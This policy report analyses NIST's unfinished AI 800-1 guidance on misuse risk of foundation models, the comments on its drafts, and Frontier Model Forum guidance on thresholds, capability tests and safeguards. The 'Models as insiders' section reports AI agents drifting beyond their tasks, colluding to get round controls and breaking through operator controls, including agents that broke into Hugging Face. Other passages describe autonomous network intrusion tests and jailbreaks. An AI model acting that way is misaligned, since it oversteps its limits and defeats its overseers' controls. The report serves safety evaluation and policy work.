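Comparison with a proxy model is cheaper for small developers. If their model does much worse on written questions about laboratory problems than a model researchers have already tested in a laboratory, they might conclude that their model's risk is manageable. The comparison is this reassuring only for weaker models. The developer of the most capable model, whose results matter most, has no stronger, better-understood model to compare it with.

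The institute advised developers to be cautious when tests disagree and to avoid wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This advice is stricter than most of the main text, probably because misuse that causes an epidemic could do much more harm than other kinds.

The advice on safeguards depends on how useful a capability is to legitimate users. Help with reviewing scientific literature has many good uses, so basic identity checks and monitoring may be enough. Help with laboratory work is valuable but could do serious harm, so a developer might also verify that the user belongs to a real institution. A few capabilities, such as evading the checks of companies that make DNA to order, have almost no legitimate use, so developers can restrict them heavily. The institute sorted seven groups of tasks this way, placing one in the first category, four in the second and two in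 the third.

### Cyber misuse

Appendix E contains the closest thing to a worked risk calculation in AI 800-1. The institute distinguished three ways a model could increase cybercrime: automation, which lets criminals attempt more attacks with the same effort; attainment, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed; and accessibility, which enables attacks by people who previously could not carry them out.

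In the institute's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20 per cent of a criminal's time, so each attack takes 80 per cent as long as before. The criminal can then make 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks, so the risk rises to 1.25 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is a quarter of the baseline.

In the earlier example, automation raises the number of attacks from 200 to 250, which increases the damage from $20 million to $25 million at a 2 per cent success rate. Raising the success rate from 2 to 3 per cent added $10 million by itself. A developer that assessed the two effects separately would expect $15 million of extra damage. But a model that does both produces 250 attacks with a 3 per cent success rate, causing $37.5 million of damage, $17.5 million more than before. The effects multiply, so assessing capabilities one at a time can underestimate the total damage.

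The institute warned that real cases would be more complicated. The effect could be smaller if each additional target is harder to break into than the last, or larger if cheaper attacks attract more criminals. For rare disasters, it suggested multiplying the damage by the increase in likelihood and getting both figures from several independent experts. It acknowledged that there was no consensus on how best to model these risks.

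The main advantage cyber testers have over biologists is still that they can measure a model's abilities directly. They can give it real programs with known flaws, or a copy of a company network, have a computer score the result, and repeat the test overnight. Insurers, companies and governments already collect data on what cyberattacks cost, while biological attacks are so rare that there is little data for estimating a baseline.

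The institute found automatic tests less mature for social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person into giving access. It also suggested forecasting how much attackers will improve a model's performance after release, but said better methods for estimating these gains were still needed.

Measuring hacking ability is also easier than keeping it from criminals, whose requests can look the same as those of honest programmers. No large group of hacking tasks is as plainly harmful as evading the screening of DNA orders. The institute therefore put less weight on refusals and more on monitoring accounts over time and giving defenders a model first. That head start has limited value if companies are slow to install fixes, and some older systems can't receive them at all.

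### The UK's hardest simulated network, December 2026

In Appendix E, the institute noted that few benchmarks simulated entire networks and attack chains. The UK government has since built some very demanding ones. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than previous networks, and its builders had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own attack paths.

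Progress had been fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at Zero Energy, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). If the runs were independent, this is strong evidence, because a model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fastest time as 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50, which almost any criminal could afford. In Appendix E, the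 U.S. institute had advised testers to record costs because they help show who could afford such an attack.

Zero Energy is the kind of direct measurement that Appendix E describes, but no security team was watching the network. The U.S. institute had told developers to consider whether a model can try many times or faces a closely monitored target, where each mistake has serious consequences. Zero Energy is closer to the first situation. A setup error also gave the model an early advantage. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure what it can do but not what an ordinary user can get from it.

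The test also ran out of room very quickly. Appendix E recommends tests with several levels of difficulty and space for scores to rise. On Zero Energy, one model failed every time and the next two never failed, so the test can't show which of the two Astra models is better, or by how much either exceeds what the network demands. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has more detail. This security company set models tasks on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty:

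| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Scores at the top level could still rise a lot. But both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on the easy tasks than on the medium or hard ones. This may only be chance, or the levels may not match how difficult the tasks are for models. A regulator that required extra safeguards for any model able to solve "hard" tasks would need to know which explanation is correct.

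The Zero Energy result is also a real example of how a disputed baseline affects the measurement of marginal risk. GPT-6.2 Astra raised the success rate on this network from 0 to 100 per cent compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, but did no better than GPT-6 Astra. A developer that counts its own previous model among the attacker's existing tools could therefore report no marginal risk on this test for a model that breaks into a hardened network every time. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency, was more concerned with the absolute result. Constantin reported that it told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

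## Comments on the second draft and what became of it, 2025 to 2026

Readers had until 15 March 2025 to comment on the second draft of AI 800-1. At least five organisations published their comments, compared with at least 17 in the first round. All five were nonprofits or research groups, and none was a large AI developer. They mostly approved of the draft and wanted to improve its details. By December 2026, NIST had not published another version, draft or final, or announced that it was withdrawing AI 800-1.

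### Biological misuse

Two of the five wrote mainly about Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) supported the appendix. Its one suggested change was for NIST to name a suitable test for each kind of dangerous task in the appendix's table, or to say that nobody had developed one yet. This small edit would show developers which dangers they can't yet measure. SIIA had asked for something similar in 2024.

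The longest letter was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The second draft tells developers to document how a safeguard will reduce risk, and the centre asked how they would know that it does. The centre proposed adding groups to uplift studies, each using a version of the model with different safeguards.

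Suppose 25 per cent of novices complete a harmless laboratory task without a model, 40 per cent with an unprotected model and 28 per cent with a protected one. The safeguards seem to have removed 12 of the 15 points of uplift. A study with 150 people in each group would be barely large enough to show that the safeguards helped. It would need more than 1,600 people in each group to show whether the remaining three points were real. The developer would still need a red team, because novices who follow a study's instructions may not try very hard to get around the safeguards.

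The centre also wanted firmer advice against testing whether a model helps people make a dangerous pathogen by having someone try to make it. NIST calls this a close-match test and notes that organisations usually find safe substitutes more valuable. The centre wanted NIST to recommend against such tests for transmissible pathogens, because they could cause an accident and would produce a written protocol that others could misuse. In 2024 it had warned that the guidance might lead to more hazardous experiments if developers felt pressure to confirm their red teams' findings.

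Two smaller requests were to protect shared test results with proper cybersecurity and to mention extinct pathogens, such as smallpox, among the threats. People have no natural immunity to these pathogens, and information about them already exists, so an attacker would not need a model that can design a new one.

The hardest request was for AI 800-1 to cover the most capable AI models built for biology, which can predict or generate biological sequences and structures, and to mark which practices suit them. The centre, which had already asked for this in 2024, argued that the greatest danger of new pathogens comes from biological models. EBRC also thought that specialised design tools might pose the largest threat, but it noted that they may not count as foundation models and preferred separate work on them with scientists.

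They may both be right, but about different models. A very large biological model might meet the legal definition of a dual-use foundation model, while a small tool that designs one kind of molecule would not, no matter how dangerous it was.

Testing each model separately could also miss a danger. A chatbot that cannot do the work of a specialised design tool may still be able to teach a novice who could not otherwise use the tool. The two models together may then be dangerous even though each passed its own test. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security therefore wanted NIST to put more emphasis on testing how well general models help people misuse specialised ones. The second draft mentions specialised models only briefly, as an example of tools that testers might connect.

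### Limits, outsiders and monitoring

In 2024, the Center for AI Policy had specifically praised risk thresholds. NIST then removed them, and in March 2025 the Center for AI Policy asked NIST to restore the main idea, that companies should decide which levels of risk are unacceptable before they measure the risk. A developer could do this without a precise way to measure harm by committing itself to a test score, as Schuett and colleagues had proposed, and outsiders could later check whether it kept the commitment.

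NIST had also downgraded red-team independence to one factor among several. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), in its 2025 comment on the second draft, called the new version "a marked improvement" but asked for outside experts at more stages, to help write threat profiles and design tests, join red teams, and examine models before release. CDT argued that employees have a strong interest in the outcome of a risk assessment. It accepted that some information is too sensitive to share with outsiders, so it objected only to relying entirely on insiders.

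CDT wanted some of these experts to be social scientists. An engineer can test whether a model finds software flaws, but may know very little about how criminal groups choose their targets or how people spread sexual images made without consent. This information affects the estimate of harm as much as the model's test score does.

Both nonprofits wanted clearer guidance on documentation. The Center for AI Policy asked which documents developers should share beyond their public reports. CDT wanted NIST to explain the purpose of each document and wanted developers to consult the document's intended readers. Otherwise, a company could produce a summary too vague for an auditor and too technical for the public.

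CDT worried that developers monitoring for misuse would read users' private conversations indiscriminately. It recommended methods that show the developer only anonymous, aggregated prompts. Such methods could reveal a new kind of misuse, but they could easily miss a ransomware group responsible for 100 of a million monthly conversations. The developer also can't close the group's accounts without identifying them. A workable compromise might be to use aggregated data for most users and let staff read conversations only from accounts that an automatic filter has flagged.

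The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) proposed a new practice, 6.6, under which developers would regularly check how well they detect and stop misuse. They would study the cases they caught, the cases they at first missed and why safeguards failed. A developer can't count misuse it never noticed, but it could estimate its detection rate by paying testers to pose as criminals. If its monitors caught 40 of 50 fake accounts, the estimate would be 80 per cent, give or take 11 points, though real criminals might be harder to catch.

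The think tank also argued that following voluntary guidelines can be profitable. It cited a report by the consultancy Bain that found companies with an effective approach to responsible AI got twice the profit impact from their AI work. This is weak evidence that the approach caused the larger profit impact, since well-run companies may be better at both responsible AI and making money from AI.

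### Models as insiders

NIST had advised developers to consider employees who might help someone steal a model. In its comment letter, the Institute for Security and Technology suggested that the model itself could be an insider threat, since an AI agent with legitimate access might drift beyond its task or collude with other agents to get around controls. The institute acknowledged that research on this was still underdeveloped. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 came very close to what the letter had described.

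Others also wanted NIST to go beyond deliberate misuse. The Center for AI Policy accepted the document's focus but asked for a companion document on misalignment and loss of control. It also wanted incident reports to cover security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was more concerned about honest mistakes, such as a researcher following a model's instructions for a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. It called this "accidental misuse", a term that contradicts NIST's definition of misuse as deliberate.

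AI 800-1 excludes cases in which a model acts on its own, but the government later addressed them in a separate document. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) in October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. They cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and in doing so breaks through the operator's controls.

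### How the two rounds compare

| Subject | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | A main complaint of several letters | Center for AI Policy asks for examples of ways to deploy | Quiet |
| Other companies' duties | Trade associations want more of them | CDT and the Center for AI Policy welcome the new section | Mostly closed |
| Marginal risk | Critics want NIST to adopt it | No published letter objects to it | Quiet |
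| Limits on risk | MIRI wants probabilities and outside review | Center for AI Policy wants limits set before testing | Open |
| Independent experts | Some want outsiders to review thresholds and safety cases | CDT wants them at several stages | Open |
| Models built for biology | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants them covered | It asks again; EBRC prefers separate work | Open |
| The model as an insider threat | Not a main subject | Institute for Security and Technology raises it | New |

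At first sight, commenters had moved from disputing premises to suggesting changes in detail, which people usually do with a document they expect to use. In 2024, some disputed whether NIST should use the category of dual-use foundation models. In 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology supplied the text for a new practice and asked NIST to replace its life-cycle stages with a set of seven because the existing stages overlapped.

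But the people who had disputed the premises didn't publish letters in 2025. The second draft may have satisfied them, and the AI Alliance did sound pleased with it. Or they may have stopped worrying about the document once Trump revoked the order behind it, since lawmakers then seemed less likely to turn the guidance into law. Some may also have written to NIST without publishing their letters.

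Developers and their associations also had a competing deadline, because the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan until the same day, 15 March. Frontier Model Forum (2025) answered that request, calling the science of AI security and safety "still nascent" and asking the government to keep investing in it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, answered it too, in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), dated 15 March. Neither organisation seems to have published a comment on AI 800-1 that month. An organisation with one policy specialist might have had to choose, but Google and Microsoft could easily have answered both.

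*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reports that when NIST asked about the security of AI agents, it received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026, including from Amazon and Microsoft. Companies' silence on AI 800-1 therefore looks more like a judgement about that document than a general loss of interest in NIST, though it is unclear whether they found the document acceptable or irrelevant.

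The organisations that published letters in both rounds are a better test of whether comments shifted from premises to details, because the people answering were roughly the same. CDT moved towards details. It wanted bias included in 2024 but accepted a narrower document in 2025. The Johns Hopkins centre offered a lot of detailed advice but still thought the document concentrated too much on language models. The Center for AI Policy moved the other way, reopening a question of principle because NIST had removed thresholds. These three organisations don't show a general shift towards details, though they are too few to say much about the field.

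### From safety institute to CAISSI

NIST kept the comment period open after President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and updated its page on the draft on 4 February.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February. News organisations reported the same month that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of probationary employees, mostly recent hires. This threatened the institute in particular, because it was little more than a year old and many of its staff were new. It is unclear how many lost their jobs.

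On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's new remit has kept much the same wording since. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial systems. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for risks to national security, assesses foreign models, and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

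Misuse is still part of this work. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which are also the subjects of AI 800-1's two domain appendices. It is also to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. The word "demonstrable" could fit badly with the parts of AI 800-1 that ask developers to forecast a model's capabilities before they build it, but nothing in the remit rules out finishing the document.

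The latest name change followed Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to NIST's *Super intelligence*, the order directed the agency to use that term in its communications. CAISI became CAISSI, and NIST uses "SI" in its newer documents where it used "AI" in older ones.

### Still a draft

NIST has made no public statement about what happened to AI 800-1. In March 2026, a year after the deadline, NIST's page on the second draft still invited comments and did not mention a final version or a withdrawal. By November 2026, NIST's main pages on the centre and on super intelligence did not mention the document. AI 800-1 therefore remains a second public draft.

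NIST's list of "current drafts", updated on 2 March 2026, includes AI 800-1, but this is very weak evidence that the draft is still current. The list includes both versions, although the second replaced the first, and a 2021 draft on bias in AI that NIST finished in 2022.

Meanwhile, NIST released AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4, all on narrower questions of testing and monitoring. In November 2026 it released a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

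### Immature science or a new government

NIST may have stopped because nobody knew how to do much of what AI 800-1 asks for. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced AI 800-2 in January 2026, supports this explanation by describing consistent practices for AI testing as "only beginning to emerge". If developers can't yet run comparable benchmarks, which are among the simplest tests, they can hardly calculate how many extra cyberattacks a model will cause. It would then make sense for NIST to work on measurement first and return to the broader guidance later.

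But NIST had known about these problems since 2024 and published two drafts anyway. It could have finished the document and kept the second draft's footnote about the limits of the science. Several practices, such as protecting employees who report problems, don't depend on better tests. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA finished their ten practices on incidents within months of the first disclosures, in what they called a "fast-evolving area". Those practices were easier to write because they are mostly about procedures and don't require a company to calculate risk, but they still show that NIST can finish guidance while the science is unsettled.

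The political explanation fits the timing better. AI 800-1 grew out of a presidential order, and NIST stopped producing new versions after the next president revoked that order. Other work went ahead when the new administration asked for it. For example, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a finished report on AI incidents and traced the project to a federal directive, the AI Action Plan. The report covers harms from misuse as well as malfunctions, so misuse was evidently an acceptable subject.

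The administration may have objected to advice on when a company should delay a release, since NIST paused that work but kept working on how to test models. Immature science alone seems unlikely to explain the choice, because measuring models is harder than advising on procedures. But the administration could have withdrawn AI 800-1 if it strongly disliked the document, and it did not. Officials may have had other priorities and fewer people.

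NIST probably stopped because of political change, since the science did not get worse in the first half of 2025. But the science was immature, so even a finished version would have left developers to make most of the difficult judgements themselves. Some of the missing answers were also not scientific. Better tests could show how much damage a model might add, but someone would still have to decide how much is acceptable.

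Internal records could settle much of this. Evidence that staff had prepared a final text by mid-2025 and their superiors held it back would suggest a political reason, while notes showing that the editors could not agree on how to measure marginal risk would suggest a scientific one. People can request such records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold internal deliberations for 25 years.

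NIST's next steps could also provide evidence about the cause of the delay. Cyber tests have improved greatly since January 2025, so science is now much less of an obstacle to finishing the cyber appendix. If NIST finishes that appendix and leaves the biological one for later, the scientific explanation will look stronger. If it leaves both untouched while tests keep improving, politics or a lack of staff will be the more likely cause.

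## Industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, 2024 to 2026

While NIST drafted AI 800-1 and then left it unfinished, the largest American AI developers wrote their own guidance on the same problems through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 17 issue briefs and five technical reports from January 2024 to July 2026. The member companies agreed on a good deal, including the parts of a safety framework and the main kinds of test, but not on how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must act.

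### Six members and no public drafts

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee, listed the same six members in June 2026. The members fund the Forum through fees and oversee it through a board of their representatives, according to its *Our mission* page. Under the criteria on its *Membership* page, a member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which rules out most universities, customers and likely victims of misuse.

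The Frontier Model Forum's founders planned to give outsiders a role through an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, which they promised in the launch statement, *Our purpose*. The Forum still expected to have such a board in 2024, but its current governance page mentions only the executive director and the members' board.

Frontier Model Forum staff write the papers from interviews and workshops with the members' safety experts, and add outside experts' views where possible. The Forum publishes them after "careful review", according to its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page, which does not name the reviewers. Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page explains that cyber papers go through expert review partly because they could help attackers.

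The Forum does not put its briefs and reports out for public comment. It made an exception in autumn 2026 for a new framework on cyber misuse, which is open for comment until 21 December. The technical reports invite readers to email feedback after publication, but the Forum does not promise to answer. Its other documents have no record of objections like the one NIST's drafts produced, so readers can't tell which points the six companies argued over or left out because one of them disagreed.

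### Testing practices and the parts of a framework

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* came out on 31 July 2024, five days after the first draft of AI 800-1. It recommends that testers consult specialists in each risk, test the finished product as well as the model, and consider both ordinary use and deliberate attack. It also recommends varying the wording of questions, because small changes can affect scores substantially. The Forum said experts had "started to align" on these practices, but acknowledged that there was little scientific consensus behind them.

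That November, the Frontier Model Forum published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which drew on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The document recommended that a company's framework identify severe risks, set thresholds, explain how the company will test against them, describe the safeguards for each threshold, and say who oversees all this and how the framework can change.

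The Forum called this list a "preliminary consensus among member firms". The strongest item on the list is a developer's commitment to act, for instance by restricting further development and public release, if a model passes a threshold before the developer has effective safeguards. The Forum wrote that every existing framework included such a commitment.

The Forum left open how often to test models. One suggestion was to reassess whenever capabilities grow by a factor of two, four or six, but there is no unit for measuring whether a model has become twice as good at hacking. The members also hadn't agreed on whether frameworks should cover models that act on their own, though by June 2025 the Forum saw a consensus emerging that they should.

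The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published on 20 December 2024, covers terminology. It distinguishes tests of a model's maximum capabilities, before its developer adds safeguards, from tests of the model with safeguards. UK AISI's Zero Energy test was of the first kind, since the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A company that reports only that its model "failed a hacking test" hasn't said which kind it ran. The taxonomy sets no pass mark or minimum number of trials. The Forum published a companion taxonomy for biology the same day and aimed for a preliminary consensus in both.

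### Why the members preferred capability thresholds

On 7 February 2025, about three weeks after NIST had removed risk thresholds from AI 800-1, the Forum published a brief on the subject. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* distinguishes four kinds. For cyberattacks, they might look like this:

- A compute threshold: the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train the model.
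- A risk threshold: the model adds more than a one in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that costs $10 billion.
- A capability threshold: the model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help.
- An outcome-based threshold: the model would make it possible for a criminal group to shut down a power grid, in a scenario that the developer has written out beforehand.

Companies can easily measure the computing power used to train a model, but it is a poor guide to danger because better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power. The Forum would use this measure only as a first filter.

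Risk thresholds refer directly to the harm that people care about, but the risk is hard to estimate. Aviation regulators use such thresholds, for example a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and can base them on long records and well-understood ways of failing. AI developers have neither, and they would also have to predict how criminals and defenders will behave. The Forum added that setting a level of acceptable risk involves value judgements that companies should discuss with others. It thought risk thresholds might become the better foundation once reliable estimates exist.

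Most members' frameworks use capability thresholds, which are a compromise. Capabilities are easier to measure than harm, but these thresholds leave out much of what determines harm, such as how quickly companies install fixes.

The argument is convincing about measurement, but someone still has to explain why a particular capability is the dangerous one, and that requires at least a rough estimate of risk.

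According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (18 June 2025), frameworks typically use two thresholds in sequence. The first is a capability that could enable extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards. If a model has that capability, the developer adds safeguards and then uses the second threshold to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for release or further training.

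Suppose a model can find unknown flaws, and its safeguards stop 95 per cent of red-teamers' attempts to misuse it. The test in OpenAI's framework is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and in Amazon's it is whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. A company cannot tell from either phrase whether 95 per cent is enough. Capability thresholds therefore help a company decide when to start worrying, but it must still judge the risk when deciding whether to release the model.

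### No common number

None of the Forum's threshold papers sets a shared score, probability or amount of damage. The June 2025 report gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale economic harm, but notes that developers have no standard quantitative definition of severity.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, dated 12 May 2025, describes the concern that the Forum's members share as a model that significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. In mid-2025, the members' wordings differed on who these people are and what the model's help should be compared with.

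| Member | Whom the model helps | How much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | "Material uplift" | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | "Significantly assist" | Not stated in the threshold |
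| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | "Sufficient" ability to succeed | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft ("high" level) | Experts, or moderately skilled people for known weapons | "Meaningful uplift" | Currently available tools, including open models |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |

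The Forum admitted that "significant" was ambiguous and that developers had to use their own judgement. The choice of baseline may matter even more. OpenAI's baseline dates from before ChatGPT, so its comparison group would work without any modern chatbot, while Meta's comparison group could use the best models its competitors sell. The same model could easily show large uplift in one study and almost none in the other.

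The Frontier Model Forum described the choice of baseline as unresolved. A baseline fixed to one year gives a clear benchmark but could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead. A moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up.

Three members had also made their safeguards partly conditional on what competitors did. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another company released a similar system without comparable protection, provided it confirmed that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change publicly and stayed more protective than the competitor. Anthropic had a similar provision and promised to argue for regulation in such a case. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. These provisions weakened the commitment to hold back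 an unsafe model, which the Forum had found in every framework in 2024.

### Applying Amazon's cyber threshold at another company

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (13 February 2026) reports near-agreement that a model needs more scrutiny if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, or if it can carry out a whole attack by itself.

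Amazon's threshold, as it stood that month, covers a model that gives "material uplift" to a moderately skilled person, beyond other publicly available research or tools. With its help, the person could discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. This is one of the more precise wordings, since it even gives an example of moderate skill, an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. A second developer that wanted to apply it identically would still need to know:

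- whether a self-taught hacker with no degree counts as moderately skilled
- whether the comparison group may use a competitor's model, which is also a publicly available tool
- how large an improvement is "material"
- whether a flaw is "high-value" because many people run the software or because a few power stations do
- whether exploitation is still automated if a person has to approve each step
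- how much time, computing power and extra software the testers gave the model
- how many successes it takes, since one lucky discovery may not repeat

Suppose the second developer recruits 80 computer security students and gives them a month. With public tools alone, 4 of 40 find a serious new flaw and build a working exploit. With the model, 12 of 40 do. The model has crossed the threshold if "material" means that the success rate at least doubles, but it is well below the threshold if "material" means that at least half the students succeed. If the comparison group can also use a competitor's latest model and 10 of them succeed, the rate rises only from 25 to 30 per cent, and the model stays below the threshold under either definition.

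Even the first result is uncertain, because the difference of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 17 points. The developers would therefore also have to agree on how certain they need to be.

Amazon's staff may have answered all these questions internally. For other developers to apply the threshold, Amazon would have to publish the whole test procedure, including the students' qualifications, the permitted tools, the target software and the pass mark. A standards committee could settle most of this on technical grounds, but the pass mark depends on how much extra hacking people are willing to accept.

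Meta's first cyber threshold is easier to test. A model reaches it if it can automatically break into a company-sized network from start to finish, when that network follows best practice, such as installing all updates and requiring more than a password to log in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into UK AISI's Zero Energy, a hardened company network, in all 12 runs. But no security team was watching, and the Frontier Model Forum noted that companies have only limited agreement on what best practice is. If best practice includes staff who respond to alarms, the result doesn't show whether the model has reached Meta's threshold.

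The Forum classifies Google DeepMind's threshold as a capability threshold, but its wording refers to uplift sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale", and risk thresholds measure expected harm. This raises the question of whether the two categories are distinct.

The report also identifies a gap in the thresholds, which focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, even though these may be able to do the most damage. The members had not decided how to count harm from many novices who each become slightly more capable.

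### Tests, safeguards and outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published on 22 April 2025, describes how developers test whether a model has reached a threshold. They often start with a relative assessment, which takes days and compares the model's benchmark scores with those of an older model they consider safe. If the new model does better, they may run a bottleneck assessment, which tests a skill that experts think most attackers lack, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, and can take a couple of weeks. The most realistic and expensive method is a threat simulation, in which people or models rehearse a large part of an attack using harmless substitutes.

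Much of this resembles NIST's advice, and the Forum lists AI 800-1 among its sources. The Forum had published no comment on the second draft a month earlier, but the companies' silence probably didn't mean they found the document useless.

The report also includes practical details that an outsider would struggle to supply. Developers keep special versions of a model that rarely refuse requests, because a normal version's refusals may hide abilities that an attacker could unlock. Some developers were exploring ways to test a snapshot saved during training and then use automated measurements to check that later changes to the model stay within acceptable limits. The Forum warned that these techniques were not yet reliable, so developers made cautious estimates of how much a model's abilities might still change.

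The members had no agreed way to take the hardest step, which is deciding what score shows that a bottleneck has gone. Performance well below a human expert's can help rule out a danger, but the Forum did not define "well below". It also found no consensus on how to estimate harm from even a realistic simulation. Companies may also score the same benchmark differently.

The report is weaker than it needed to be on whether developers should write down their methods and scoring rules before a test. Some developers do this, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The Forum thought it could sometimes be undesirable because testers often discover design flaws during testing. But a developer could record its plan first, then document each change and the reason for it.

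The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (30 June 2025) covers the safeguards developers use to reduce these risks. The Forum's reports describe a process in which developers add safeguards to a model that crosses a capability threshold, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. There was still no settled way to prove that a safeguard works. On 18 June, the Forum had listed empirical methods for validating safeguards as part of its members' ongoing work.

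The Frontier Model Forum published *Third-Party Assessments* on 4 August 2025. According to the report, outside assessors can confirm a developer's tests, try their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The report recommends repeating tests whose results fall close to a threshold. For example, if a company must act when its model exploits 20 of 100 test flaws, a score of 18 is worth retesting because chance alone can move it by about four in either direction. The Forum gave no rule for which result counts if the outside assessor then gets 22.

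The members treated outside assessment as a complement to internal work, not a replacement. They differed in their aims and approaches, and the Forum noted that few organisations were qualified to carry out such assessments and that prescribed standards for them "do not exist at this time". CDT had asked NIST that March for outside experts to be involved at several stages of a developer's work, but the Forum left the timing and depth of their involvement to the developer.

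### Agents and jailbreaks in 2026

The Forum's 2026 papers cover narrower and more urgent subjects. In January it published a brief on monitoring a model's written reasoning, followed by briefs on adversarial distillation in February, sharing information about incidents in May and securing AI agents in June. Adversarial distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. Meserole told Congress that this can transfer the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Two briefs in July covered testing in several languages and combining AI agents with biological tools. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had urged NIST to address a subject similar to the second.

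In the testimony, Meserole summarised the advice on agents. Developers should protect the model, the software around it, the environment where it runs and the outside tools it can use. The model and its software can fail unpredictably, so firm limits on the environment and tools have to contain the damage. For riskier uses, no single agent should be able to do all three of these things: read private data, receive untrusted material and communicate with the outside world. This restriction makes agents less useful, and Meserole left the companies that deploy them to decide how to balance usefulness against risk.

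That autumn, the Frontier Model Forum opened a cyber framework for comment. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a common way to rate jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The framework is a small step towards repeatable measurement because the Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. The Forum's earlier threshold papers reported no such check.

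### Should developers draft the rules?

The best argument for letting industry draft guidance is that the Forum's member companies have the models, the test results and the people who ran the tests. Industry can also publish quickly. The Forum released four technical reports in about 15 weeks in 2025, while voting and commenting alone can take 38 weeks for an ISO standard.

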